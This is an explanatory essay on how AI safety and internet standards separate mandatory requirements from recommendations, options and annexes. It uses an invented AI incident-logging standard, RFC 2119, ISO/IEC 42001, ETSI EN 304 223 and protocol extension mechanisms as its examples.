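# Mandatory requirements and optional extensions in AI safety standards

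## Standards, requirements and conformance

A technical standard is a published document that describes how to build, do or measure something in enough detail that people working independently can get matching results. Standards define the size of a bank card and the format in which a browser asks a server for a web page. Most standards are voluntary unless a statute, a contract or a large customer requires a company to follow them. Their force comes from the claim of conformance, which is a statement that a product or an organisation meets every requirement that applies to it. Other people can check whether that statement is true.

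Only part of a standard determines whether a company conforms to it. Standards also contain advice, optional features, worked examples, and passages about what the next version might contain, often on the same page as the requirements. People who write AI safety standards must therefore decide, for nearly every sentence, whether a company that ignores it can still claim to conform.

### Who writes them

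The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic. Anybody may take part, as an individual rather than as a representative of a company or country. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an agreed account of how to do something, for those who want to do it. The IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. It bases its decisions on "rough consensus and running code", meaning the combined judgement of the participating engineers and their experience of software that already works. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for web formats. Its working groups publish drafts and take comments from members and the public.

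Countries matter more at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Experts in a working group write the draft, and the national bodies then vote on it. Under the common procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), a final draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee should have reached consensus well before that vote, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether consensus exists, and a party that keeps objecting has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft.

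CEN and CENELEC write standards for Europe and have a joint committee on AI. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and much of computing, and companies can join it directly. A company, trade association or charity can also run a private scheme, in which it writes its own rules and decides who may display its mark. It does not have to circulate drafts or hold a vote.

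### A standard short enough to print

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to hold on to. Suppose a committee publishes a standard for logging AI incidents. It applies to operators, meaning firms that run an AI system which affects customers or the public. An incident is any event in which the system harms somebody or breaks the operator's own rules of use. The rest of the text is this:

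- Clause 1. The operator shall record every incident within 72 hours of discovering it.
- Clause 2. The operator shall keep each record for at least three years.
- Clause 3. The operator should have staff from outside the system's own team review the log every quarter.
- Clause 4. The operator may supply the log to customers as a file in a common format.
- Annex A (informative). A later version may call for tamper-proof logs, in which nobody can alter or remove a record unnoticed.

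Clauses 1 and 2 are requirements, which an operator must meet for its claim of conformance to be true. Clause 3 is a recommendation, which the operator may depart from, though some standards allow this only for a good reason. Clause 4 defines an optional extension, which an operator can leave out. Annex A states a future direction, which later versions may include. Standards usually signal these differences with the verbs "shall", "should" and "may". The IETF defines its set of verbs in RFC 2119, and ISO and IEC define theirs in their drafting rules.

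Normative text sets out a standard's provisions, so all four clauses here are normative. Informative text explains, illustrates or advises, and conformance does not depend on it. Normative text can be optional, as clause 3 shows, though newcomers tend to read "normative" as "mandatory". W3C's *QA Framework* (2005), a draft guide for people who write web specifications, separates the two ideas in a table. The guide's thirteen Requirements are normative and required, its Good Practices are normative and optional, and its explanations and examples are informative. An example elsewhere in the draft contradicts the table by listing the Good Practices as informative.

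In an example with three firms, a chatbot company does only what clauses 1 and 2 require. A bank has the most elaborate log of the three, with a tamper-proof store and a quarterly outside review, but its data-protection office deletes all records after a year. A recruitment agency meets both requirements, holds the reviews and supplies the file.

| | Chatbot company | Bank | Recruitment agency |
|---|---|---|---|
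| Records within 72 hours (requirement) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps records three years (requirement) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quarterly outside review (recommendation) | No | Yes | Yes |
| File in common format (optional extension) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-proof log (future direction) | No | Yes | No |
| **Verdict** | **Conforms** | **Does not conform** | **Conforms** |

The bank fails on clause 2 alone, and nothing it does elsewhere can make up for that, because conformance depends only on whether a firm meets every requirement that applies to it. This is unfair in a sense, since a customer who worries mainly about falsified records might sensibly prefer the bank's log to the chatbot company's.

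### Making the claim and checking it

Companies word their claims differently unless a standard gives them the wording, so W3C advises authors to supply it. A usable claim names the standard and its version, the product and its version, the kind of conformance and the date. The chatbot company might write that on 1 March 2027 its assistant, version 4.2, claims conformance as an operator to version 1.0 of the logging standard. W3C also suggests a checklist on which the maker ticks each mandatory or optional feature the product has. The bank would have more ticks than the chatbot company. A tick means only that the maker says the feature is there, whether or not anybody has tested it.

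*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the European committee CEN-CENELEC on how to assess AI systems, defines conformity assessment in the usual way, as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not met. A maker can do the assessment itself, or an outside body can do it by testing, inspection or certification, in which the outside body attests to the result. In Europe, a national accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is fit to carry out a particular kind of assessment, and the accreditation body must itself follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. For outside assessment of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, CEN-CENELEC prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. The result matters more in the EU because following an officially cited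 standard creates a presumption that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

How hard a requirement is to check depends on how the committee wrote it. For clause 2, an assessor can look for three-year-old records, but if the firm only began logging last spring, the assessor can only examine its deletion settings. Clause 1 is harder to check because an incident that nobody wrote down leaves no trace in the log, so the assessor has to search complaints and support tickets for incidents that should have been logged. W3C recommends that authors write a test assertion, a measurable or testable statement, for each requirement as they draft it. If they can't write one, the requirement is probably flawed.

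### The deletion test

A quick way to test whether a passage of a standard affects conformance is to delete it and judge the firms again. If no verdict changes, the passage is conformance-neutral. Annex A, clause 3 and clause 4 are all conformance-neutral, because after deleting any one of them, the chatbot company and the agency still conform and the bank still fails. Clause 2 is not, because the bank would conform without it.

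All three firms meet clause 1, so deleting it changes none of their verdicts, yet it is plainly a requirement. The test therefore has to cover every firm that could exist. A firm that writes up its incidents after six weeks fails now and would pass without clause 1, and one such firm, even an imaginary one, is enough to show that the clause is a requirement. In symbols, let C(S) be the set of all possible firms that conform to a standard S. A passage p is conformance-neutral exactly when C(S) = C(S without p). If the committee states the same requirement in two places, each statement is neutral by itself, because the other still imposes the requirement. An editor who relied on the test and deleted both would therefore change the standard.

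Suppose the committee adds a sentence to clause 4 requiring any operator that supplies the file to use a fixed set of field names. The agency's file uses different names, so the agency now fails, while the chatbot company is unaffected because it supplies no file. The file is still optional, but the text about it now affects conformance. W3C quotes a tidier arrangement from SOAP 1.2, a protocol for messages between programs, in which anyone who implements an add-on must meet its mandatory rules to claim conformance with the add-on. A maker whose add-on is faulty therefore loses that claim, but its claim to conform to the main standard is unaffected. W3C similarly advises people who write extensions that a product that conforms to the main standard without an extension should still conform when the extension is added.

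The label "informative" can also mislead when the text it covers affects conformance verdicts. If the committee had put its definition of "incident" in an informative annex, deleting that annex would leave each assessor to decide what counts as an incident, and some verdicts would change.

The test also depends on "conforms" having a single meaning, and in some standards it has more than one. HTTP 1.1, a version of the protocol for fetching web pages, had two grades of conformance, one for software that meets every requirement and a higher one for software that also follows every recommendation. Software that ignores a recommendation can therefore still qualify for the lower grade, but not the higher one.

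### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a growing gap between a standard's requirements and either what conforming products do or what is needed to address current risks. The word covers three easily confused processes, here called divergence, relabelling and ageing.

Divergence occurs when conforming products differ from one another. The chatbot company and the agency both conform, but a customer can merge only the agency's log with those of other suppliers. One recommendation and one option allow four conforming patterns, and each further yes-or-no choice doubles the number. W3C give a real example from XSLT 1.0, a language for transforming documents. At six separate points, the specification lets a processor either raise an error or recover in a prescribed way, so it permits 2⁶, or 64, conforming behaviours. This figure probably overstates the variation users met in practice, since W3C add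 that a typical implementer would be content to make one choice for all six.

In relabelling, the text stays the same but people stop treating its labels as written. Suppose every large customer refuses to deal with an operator that does not supply the file in clause 4. The clause still contains "may", and the chatbot company still conforms without supplying the file, but it has lost its market. Or suppose so many firms delete their records after a year that assessors stop failing them for it. Clause 2 has then become optional without a vote. The deletion test does not detect either change because it examines only the wording, but checking what implementers have built does. W3C describes a working group that tested its draft specification and found that, in places, implementers used a much narrower set of values than the text allowed. The group could then narrow the text to match.

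Ageing means that the text falls behind the technology, partly because reaching agreement takes time. At ISO and IEC the default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. This timetable took effect on 5 October 2026, and ISO (2026) describes it in a letter to its committees as stricter than the previous one. From May 2027 each document will also carry a stability date, the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay unchanged. That date can be up to five years away for a first edition and up to twelve years away after each confirmation. Up to about nine years can therefore pass between the start of a project and the first scheduled review of its result. Alvestrand thought that a document delivered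 even one year after the core decisions was very often far less useful.

Nine years is a maximum, because a committee can start a revision at any time, although the revision is a new project with its own 36-month limit. ISO/IEC do not let a committee avoid this process by issuing corrections that only update old information or clarifications that alter a provision. A committee in a hurry can publish a Publicly Available Specification, a lesser document that needs only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. It lapses within six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Slow revision is also useful to firms, since one that has built its log around version 1.0 does not want version 1.1 a few months later.

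AI standards age especially quickly because AI systems change faster than any of these periods. Developers of large models release new ones several times a year, so a logging standard that took the full four years would come out many models after the ones its authors knew. The systems also change in kind. In a standard written with chatbots in mind, an incident would be a bad answer, and 72 hours is a fair limit for an employee who writes up a few bad answers a week. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself with software tools, can take thousands of actions overnight. After an accident, investigators need the sequence of those actions, but clauses 1 and 2 don't cover sequences, so the operator could conform to the letter and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did. Firms can also replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name, so by June a conformance claim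 dated March may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

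## Requirement words and annexes

The verdicts on the three firms in the logging example depended on the verbs "shall", "should" and "may", which each standards body defines differently. "Should" is weaker in ISO standards than in internet protocols, and "must", which imposes a requirement in internet protocols, does not impose one in ISO standards.

### The IETF's capital letters

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119, defines the IETF's requirement words in three pages. MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL mark an absolute requirement. SHOULD and RECOMMENDED mean that valid reasons may exist in particular circumstances to ignore an item, but that an implementer has to understand the full implications and weigh them carefully first. MAY and OPTIONAL mark an item that is truly optional, so one vendor may include it because a market demands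 it and another may leave it out. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the matching negatives. Authors adopt these definitions by pasting a standard sentence near the beginning of a specification.

SHOULD asks for some thought before a departure, but Bradner does not ask anybody to write the reasons down. An assessor who finds a product without a recommended feature can't tell from the product whether its maker weighed the matter or never read that page. (Some safety-engineering standards do ask for a written reason, and grade techniques by how strongly they recommend them.)

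Bradner wrote that the key words "are often capitalized", which left people unsure what a lower-case "must" meant. The memo uses both forms in consecutive sentences: authors "must" use imperatives sparingly, and "MUST" use them only for certain purposes. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017; RFC 8174) settled the question by giving the words their defined meanings only in capitals and treating them as ordinary English in lower case. It also added NOT RECOMMENDED to the standard sentence, because the original memo had defined the phrase but left it out of that sentence.

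Text without capitalized key words can still impose requirements. Leiba points out that authors need not use the key words at all, and that a lot of normative text does without them. If a specification states that a length field is two bytes long, a program that sends four bytes breaks the protocol, even though the sentence has no capitalized key word. Searching an RFC for MUST will find some of its requirements, possibly most, but not reliably all.

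### "Shall" at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC keep their drafting rules in Part 2 of their Directives. The ninth edition, ISO/IEC (2021), applies to drafts registered after 1 October 2021. It was still current in 2026, since the new edition of Part 1, which covers procedures, refers readers to "Part 2:2021" in passages quoted by the Japanese standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026).

The eighth edition, published by ISO/IEC in 2018, defines a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", which anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. A recommendation conveys a choice or course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable, "without necessarily mentioning or excluding others". A permission conveys consent or liberty to do something. The table compares the two vocabularies.

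| Force | IETF, in capitals | ISO and IEC | What it asks of a firm that claims conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | shall | Meet it |
| Recommendation | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | should | IETF: weigh the implications before departing. ISO and IEC: nothing |
| Permission | MAY, OPTIONAL | may | IETF: be ready to work with products that chose differently. ISO and IEC: nothing |
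| Possibility or capability | No defined word | can | Nothing |
| Constraint from outside, such as a law | No defined word | must | Nothing under the standard, though the law still applies |

The last row causes the most trouble. ISO and IEC use "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or the conditions in a particular country, and they add that the word does not make such a constraint a requirement of the document. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct citations, according to a notice at the front of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

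"May not" has also been awkward because in everyday English it can either forbid something or leave it open. The eighth edition replaced "need not" with "may not" as the negative form of a permission, and the ninth edition stopped allowing negative permissions. A standard written between the two editions can therefore use "may not" without forbidding anything.

The ninth edition also limits provisions to the verbal forms in its tables. This makes an ISO standard easier to search than an RFC, because a committee that follows the rules can't word a requirement as a plain description. A search for "shall" will still miss instructions, which ISO/IEC treat as a separate type of provision and write in the imperative, as in "heat the sample to 80 °C".

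### Options that carry duties

The IETF word MAY marks an option, but its definition contains two MUSTs. According to Bradner, a product without the option MUST be prepared to work with one that has it, perhaps with reduced functionality, and a product with the option MUST be prepared to work with one that lacks it, except for the feature the option provides.

Suppose the operators in the logging example send each other incident reports over a network, under a protocol that says a report MAY carry a severity score. The chatbot company never sends scores. If its software crashes whenever the recruitment agency sends a report with a score, the software violates the protocol, even though the company was free to leave scores out of its own reports. If the sentence about scores were deleted, the crash would no longer be a violation. The option therefore fails the deletion test, because C(S without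 p) contains products that C(S) does not, and the passage is not conformance-neutral.

An earlier definition of MAY doesn't include the duty to interoperate. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1122; Braden, 1989) defined MUST, SHOULD and MAY for computers attached to the internet, and its MAY only lets one vendor include an optional item and another omit it. The ISO "may" is also just a permission, so an ISO committee that wants products with and without an option to work together has to write a "shall" requiring it. The difference matters a good deal for protocols through which AI systems exchange messages, but hardly at all for much of AI governance, where a practice such as one firm's quarterly review doesn't need to interoperate with anything at another firm.

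A committee can also attach a requirement to an option. This conditional requirement has the form "if O, then R", and a product breaks it only by having O without R. Braden gives an example in the rules for trailers, a way of rearranging the data in a packet that can save computers some copying. A computer MAY use trailers, but only after verifying that the machine at the other end implements them. If its software can't negotiate this separately for each destination, the default configuration MUST switch trailers off. These rules are needed because only packets of certain sizes get rearranged. When one machine uses trailers and the other doesn't, some packets are lost while others arrive normally, which makes the symptoms very confusing.

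Recommendations can be conditional in the same way. Every host MUST be able to discard out-of-date entries from its table of local network addresses. If it does this with a timeout, the length of the timeout SHOULD be configurable. This recommendation does not apply to a host that uses another method.

When an optional feature is a safety feature, each conditional requirement attached to it gives a cautious firm another reason to leave it out, because a firm without the feature can't break that requirement. Without any requirements, though, firms could ship the feature broken and still claim conformance. A careless implementation of trailers, for example, lost other people's packets.

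### Compliance in two grades

Braden also made SHOULD count towards a product's compliance grade. A product that fails any MUST for the protocols it implements is not compliant. A product that satisfies every MUST is "unconditionally compliant" if it also satisfies every SHOULD and "conditionally compliant" if it does not. HTTP 1.1 had two similar grades. The names are confusing, because conditional compliance has nothing to do with conditional requirements.

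Deleting a SHOULD can't change whether a product complies, but it can raise the product's grade. Deleting a plain MAY does neither.

On the plainest reading, a vendor that rejected a recommendation for a sound technical reason gets the same grade as one that forgot about it, even though the definition of SHOULD allows for valid reasons not to comply. The grades also did little to distinguish the products of the time. By Braden's account, most implementations in 1989 failed at least one requirement and so had no grade, and the document described an ideal to move towards. Bradner later kept the three definitions, with small changes, and left out the grades.

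### When to use the strong words

A good product can fail over a trivial MUST, as the bank's elaborate log failed over one clause. Braden thought a bare list of requirements would be dangerous, partly because some required features are more important than others. Bradner's answer was to restrict the requirement words to cases where interoperation actually requires them, or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm, such as retransmitting data so often that it clogs a network for everybody. Authors are not to use the words to impose a method that interoperation doesn't need.

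Most provisions in an AI safety standard have little to do with interoperation, so under this advice its writers would have to justify each MUST by the harm it limits. That test is workable but loose, since almost any precaution limits some harm. The memo's advice on security also applies well to AI safety. It says writers should take the time to explain the effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD, because these may be very subtle and most implementers were not part of the committee's discussions.

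ISO and IEC reach a similar position in a different way. Committees must express requirements as performance rather than design wherever possible. The eighth edition gives the example of a piece of furniture. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, whereas a performance requirement would state the load the table must withstand without specifying its legs. ISO/IEC concede that performance requirements can lead to long and costly tests. They also bar requirements that nobody can verify, citing "sufficiently strong" as wording to avoid.

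A performance requirement for an AI system might cap the share of attacks that succeed against it and let the developer choose the defences. The standards committee would then have to specify the attacks, and attackers would keep inventing new ones. Requiring a process, such as a risk assessment, avoids that problem, but an assessor can confirm only that the firm carried it out.

### What an annex can impose

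Committees move long or detailed material into annexes at the back of a document. These annexes can be mandatory, though newcomers often assume they are optional. All eighteen annexes to ISO/IEC's own procedures are normative, including one on choosing committee leaders.

The drafting rules call some parts of a standard mandatory, conditional or optional. These labels can mislead readers because they are about what the committee must include in the document, not what a firm has to do. The scope is mandatory because every standard must have one, and an introduction is optional because the committee may decide not to write it.

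Normative text can be advisory, like clause 3 of the logging standard, and so can a whole normative annex. Conversely, ISO/IEC clarified in the 2018 edition that informative annexes may contain optional requirements, and the list of significant changes in the 2021 edition includes no change to that rule. For example, anyone who chooses to use an optional test method has to follow its steps.

Suppose the logging standard gains an Annex B (informative), which describes a way to test tamper-proof logs and includes the sentence "The tester shall attempt at least 100 deletions." The recruitment agency buys a tamper-proof store and attempts only 20 deletions. It still conforms to the standard, because the annex is informative, but it can't truthfully claim to have tested its log by the method in Annex B. Deleting the annex wouldn't change which firms conform to the standard, so the annex is conformance-neutral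 by the deletion test. But without the annex, a claim to have used its method would be meaningless. The deletion test therefore needs a separate run for each claim that firms make.

What a firm loses by breaking a conditional requirement therefore depends on where the committee puts it. If the rule on field names had been in an informative annex instead of clause 4, the agency would have lost only the narrower claim, like the maker of a faulty SOAP add-on. A committee that wants firms to experiment with a new safety feature has good reason to choose the annex, but the main text is better if the feature is dangerous when a firm gets it wrong.

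A cross-reference can make an optional annex mandatory. If the committee adds a clause 5, "The operator shall test its log by the method in Annex B", the hundred deletions become compulsory whatever the annex's heading says. ISO and IEC treat references to other documents the same way. Such a reference is normative when the text cites the other document so that some or all of its content "constitutes requirements of this document".

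Braden instead kept explanation next to the rules, in passages headed DISCUSSION or IMPLEMENTATION. In the discussion of trailers, one sentence is worded as a requirement even though it appears under a heading for explanation: both hosts MUST understand the protocol if they use it. The ambiguity matters little here, because the rule just above already forbids using trailers with a machine that lacks them, but readers have no general way to tell whether such a sentence is binding.

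### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. It contains no test that a model has to pass. Its main clauses follow the structure ISO and IEC prescribe for management system standards generally, and its four annexes differ in how binding they are.

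| Part | Label | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | Normative | Requirements for every organisation that claims conformance |
| Annex A: 38 controls | Normative | Worded with "shall", but an organisation can exclude a control if it justifies doing so |
| Annex B: guidance on carrying out the controls | Normative | Advice, which an organisation can depart from without a recorded justification |
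| Annex C: possible objectives and sources of risk | Informative | None |
| Annex D: use in different sectors | Informative | None |

A control is a measure that reduces a risk. One control in Annex A requires the organisation to keep event logs at least while the AI system is in use. The organisation first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs to treat them. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. Finally, it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A hospital that buys all its AI systems might exclude several controls on design and development because it does neither. An organisation can also add its own controls.

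The "shall" in an Annex A control therefore binds an organisation only once its own risk assessment, or some outside obligation, has made the control necessary. Clause 6 unconditionally requires the organisation to explain every exclusion. If a control were deleted from the annex, an organisation that needs it for its own risks would still have to keep it, but one that had left it out without giving a reason would now pass instead of failing. The control is therefore not conformance-neutral under the deletion test, though an organisation that doesn't need it only has to write a sentence explaining its exclusion.

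This flexibility lets one standard serve both a ten-person start-up and an international bank, which no fixed list of 38 measures could sensibly do. It also means that two certified organisations can have very different controls. Customers have to ask for the statement of applicability to see the differences, because the certificates don't show them. An auditor can reject a poor justification, but the organisation writes both the risk assessment and the justifications based on it, so much depends on how rigorously the auditor questions them.

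### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's cybersecurity standard for AI has no statement of applicability, and its force lies almost entirely in its verbs. It covers AI models and systems that somebody will deploy, and leaves out systems that academics build purely for research. ETSI first published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December, with 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standards. Its 13 principles run from staff training to the disposal of old models, and under them stand 72 numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave the same total for the April version and called them "trackable principles". That phrase hides the fact that nearly a third of the 72 in the current text are recommendations. A count by verb gives:

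| Phase | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Development | 21 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Deployment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| End of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **All phases** | **45** | **23** | **4** | **72** |

A typical "shall" provision requires developers and system operators (the firms that deploy or maintain a system) to publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A typical "should" provision advises them to use independent security testers with skills relevant to their systems. One of the four mixed provisions requires developers to keep an audit trail of their system design and maintenance plans and recommends that they share it with the operators who use the system.

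No provision uses "may". The closest to a permission comes in a recommendation that developers log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. ETSI adds that developers "can" make this log available to operators and users. In the ISO vocabulary, "can" expresses a possibility and "may" a permission, but the difference has no practical effect here because no firm needs permission to share its own log.

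A firm can thus ignore 23 provisions and the advisory parts of four more and still conform. For example, the principle headed "Monitor the system's behaviour" is worded as a command, but only one of its four provisions is a requirement. Operators must log system and user actions. The other three provisions recommend that they analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour, monitor the system's internal states, and track its performance over time. By contrast, all six provisions on the supply chain are requirements.

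Provisions that use "shall" are not always precise. Developers "shall" put "proportionate protections" in place for training data or model weights that could be confidential, and operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they find, in line with the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a firm has done either. The record of training data, which anybody could check in a few minutes, only "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Under ISO's rule on verifiability, the training-data provision would be a better candidate for "shall". ETSI may have made it a recommendation because such records are expensive to keep for data gathered from millions of pages, but it gives no reason in the standard.

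Several provisions are conditional requirements. A developer that offers outside customers an API, a channel through which their software can use the system, has to apply controls against attacks through it. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the documentation with users. Building in the capability for human oversight is only a recommendation, but where oversight serves as a risk control, developers or operators "shall" design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to make it reduce the risk. A firm that names human review as a safeguard therefore takes on work that a firm relying on automatic filters avoids. The rule is sensible, since a reviewer who can't follow the system's outputs protects nobody, but it also gives firms a small incentive not to mention oversight in their risk assessments.

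The standard lists no normative references, so a firm can conform without following any other document. The informative references include OpenAI's 2023 framework for managing the risks of its most capable models and ETSI's own specification for assessing conformance to this standard. Since that specification is only informative, assessors can use other methods, and two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same firm.

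In ETSI's rules, one recommendation affects what a requirement covers. Developers "shall" ensure that every model they release has gone through security testing, but only "should" treat a major update as a new version that needs new testing. A developer that replaced much of a tested model could therefore argue that the old test still counts.

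## Optional extensions in internet and agent protocols

A firm that skips one of ETSI's recommendations doesn't have to tell anybody. Developers of programs that exchange messages have less freedom, because an unexpected item from one program can crash another that someone else wrote. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, programs with an optional feature and programs without it must be able to work together, and the protocol has to give them a way to do so.

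### What it takes to carry an option

Suppose the recruitment agency wants its incident reports to name the AI model involved, but the designers of the reporting protocol didn't anticipate this. The agency needs an extension point, which is a space in the message that the designers left open for later additions. It also needs a label for the item that nobody else uses for something different. Its software has to check whether the chatbot company's software supports the item, which is usually possible because each program announces what it supports. The company's software needs a rule for items it doesn't recognise, most often to ignore them. The agency's software also needs a fallback for partners that lack the extension, such as sending the report without the name.

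Protocols support optional extensions in different ways. An email begins with header fields, each with a name and a value. Mail programs ignore names they don't know, so a sender can add a field without first checking that the recipient supports it. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the client (the program that opens the connection) lists the options it supports. The server chooses from that list and must ignore any options it doesn't recognize.

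Reserved space can go unused if nobody defines how to use it. The designers of IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, reserved an eighth of all addresses without defining their use. Engineers later assigned half of that block to multicast, which sends one message to many receivers. According to the Internet Architecture Board document *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), nobody has managed to use the other half, about 268 million addresses. Using them would require every machine on a message's path to accept their new meaning, and no negotiation can include all of those machines.

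A few broken products do less harm to an optional extension if connections can fall back to working without it. Thomson and Pauly compare two extensions to TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data in order. Multipath TCP uses several network routes at once. If equipment along the way blocks it, the connection continues without it, so anybody can switch it on and benefit wherever it works. TCP Fast Open, which speeds up the start of a connection, depends on nearly every network tolerating it, and the very few network paths that didn't were enough to stop its deployment.

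### How permitted variation multiplies

An extension is only one of the ways in which conforming products can differ. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal (2005), in *Variability in Specifications*, a W3C note for people who write specifications, list seven:

| Kind of variation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class of product | The specification covers several kinds of thing | SVG 1.1, a graphics format, has six, including files and viewers |
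| Profile | A subset for one use or community | SVG Tiny, for mobile phones |
| Module | A bundle of related features | Audio, separate from video |
| Level | One of a series of nested subsets | The levels of W3C's accessibility guidelines |
| Discretionary item | A choice the specification leaves to the implementer | Whether a program validates its data |
| Deprecation | An old feature on its way out | Some features of HTML 4.01 |
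| Extensibility | Additions by outside parties | A field that one vendor defines |

Discretionary items are points on which the committee writing a specification knew that products would vary and decided to allow it. An implementer may choose from a fixed list of behaviours, include or omit a well-defined feature, or fill in something the specification leaves open, such as how a database stores its records. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal advise giving every discretionary item an identifier so that people can compare products. They distinguish these items from behaviour that a committee chose to leave unspecified, such as what a program does when its input contains several errors at once.

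The note's main warning is that different kinds of variation multiply each other. This is worse in a protocol because it has two sides. Six independent optional features allow 64 possible clients and 64 possible servers, which makes 4,096 pairings, too many for a developer to test. But if no feature affects another, each needs only four tests, for a total of 24: both sides have it, only the client has it, only the server has it, or neither does. Most of that reduction disappears once features interact, so the note tells authors to assess each pair of dimensions and write down any limits on combining them. HTML 4.01 does this by allowing deprecated features in its Transitional profile and forbidding them in its Strict one.

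Variation can also help. If a specification is too large for most developers to implement in full, a few well-chosen profiles may work better than thousands of partial implementations that each omit something different. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal therefore object only to "excessive" variability, or more than the benefit to interoperability justifies, and they leave it to specification writers to justify each choice.

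### Experimental names that became permanent

In 1975 Brian Harvey suggested that sites could begin the names of their local additions to FTP, an early protocol for transferring files, with the letter X. The 1982 email standard built on this by guaranteeing that no official extension field would ever start with "X-". Designers of web protocols, address books and directories also adopted the prefix, and developers understood the X to mean "experimental" or "extension". It was an easy way to keep private names from colliding with official ones.

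Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham (2012), in *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (RFC 6648), explain how marking experimental fields with "X-" went wrong. Suppose a developer ships a field called X-Foo, other developers copy it, and a committee then standardises it as Foo. Older programs support only X-Foo, and some newer ones might support only Foo. To keep everything working, developers of new programs keep supporting X-Foo indefinitely, and the experimental name becomes a standard in practice. For this reason, applications using the web standard HTTP were supposed to treat "x-gzip" as equivalent to "gzip". The specification of the email field Archived-At also had to describe X-Archived-At, which programs MAY read but SHOULD NOT produce.

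Treating a feature's old and new names as equivalent also creates a security problem, because a program that does so can miss any changes a committee's review made to the feature's behavior, perhaps to fix a vulnerability.

Saint-Andre and colleagues advise developers to assume that any name they create might become standard, and to choose a meaningful, unused name without the X- prefix. Software MUST NOT infer from a name whether an item is standard or secure. Protocol designers should set up registries where adding a name is simple, with a provisional list alongside the permanent one if that helps. A firm that wants a private name can include its domain name in it. Saint-Andre and colleagues do not discourage experiments, and they leave existing X- names to the people who maintain them.

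One objection was that the prefix stops people from confusing a private item with an official one of the same name. Saint-Andre and colleagues reply that implementers blur the distinction anyway once they have to support both, and that a committee can easily pick another name if the obvious one is taken. Another objection was that the IETF sets aside protocol numbers for experiments. The memo still accepts a private range where a protocol uses short numeric codes, because numbers can run out and names almost never do.

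### Extension points that rusted shut

X- names caused trouble because people used them too much, but an extension point can also fail because nobody uses it. If a server crashes whenever it receives an option it doesn't know, the bug causes no trouble while clients offer only familiar options, so the faulty code can spread for years. When somebody introduces a new option, connections fail, and users blame the client because it is the part that changed. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701), compares a protocol with this problem to a joint that has rusted shut.

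The best-known case comes from TLS itself. A client used to announce the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the highest version they shared. The design was sound, but so many servers and network devices mishandled unfamiliar version numbers that the designers of TLS 1.3 replaced it with a new mechanism. TLS also has a field in which a client names the site it wants to reach. The designers allowed for several types of name but defined only the domain name, and implementations became so inconsistent that engineers gave up on adding another type. In the domain name system, new record types once took years of coordination to introduce, so the designers of an anti-spam measure put its data into general-purpose text records instead.

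Thomson and Pauly conclude that even a well-designed extension point keeps working only if it is actively used. The best protection is to make a protocol's ordinary operation depend on the extension point. A mail program must handle header fields to deliver mail, and it receives unfamiliar ones all the time, so its developers soon discover any mistakes. Thomson and Pauly also recommend having fewer extension points, so that frequent additions of one kind keep the mechanism working for rarer ones. Their evidence is a set of case histories, which makes it hard to separate disuse from other causes, but the cases come from several quite different protocols. Their counter-example is SNMP, a network management protocol whose first version required programs to discard any message with a different version number. Later versions were introduced without much trouble, probably because the rule was so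 clear and simple.

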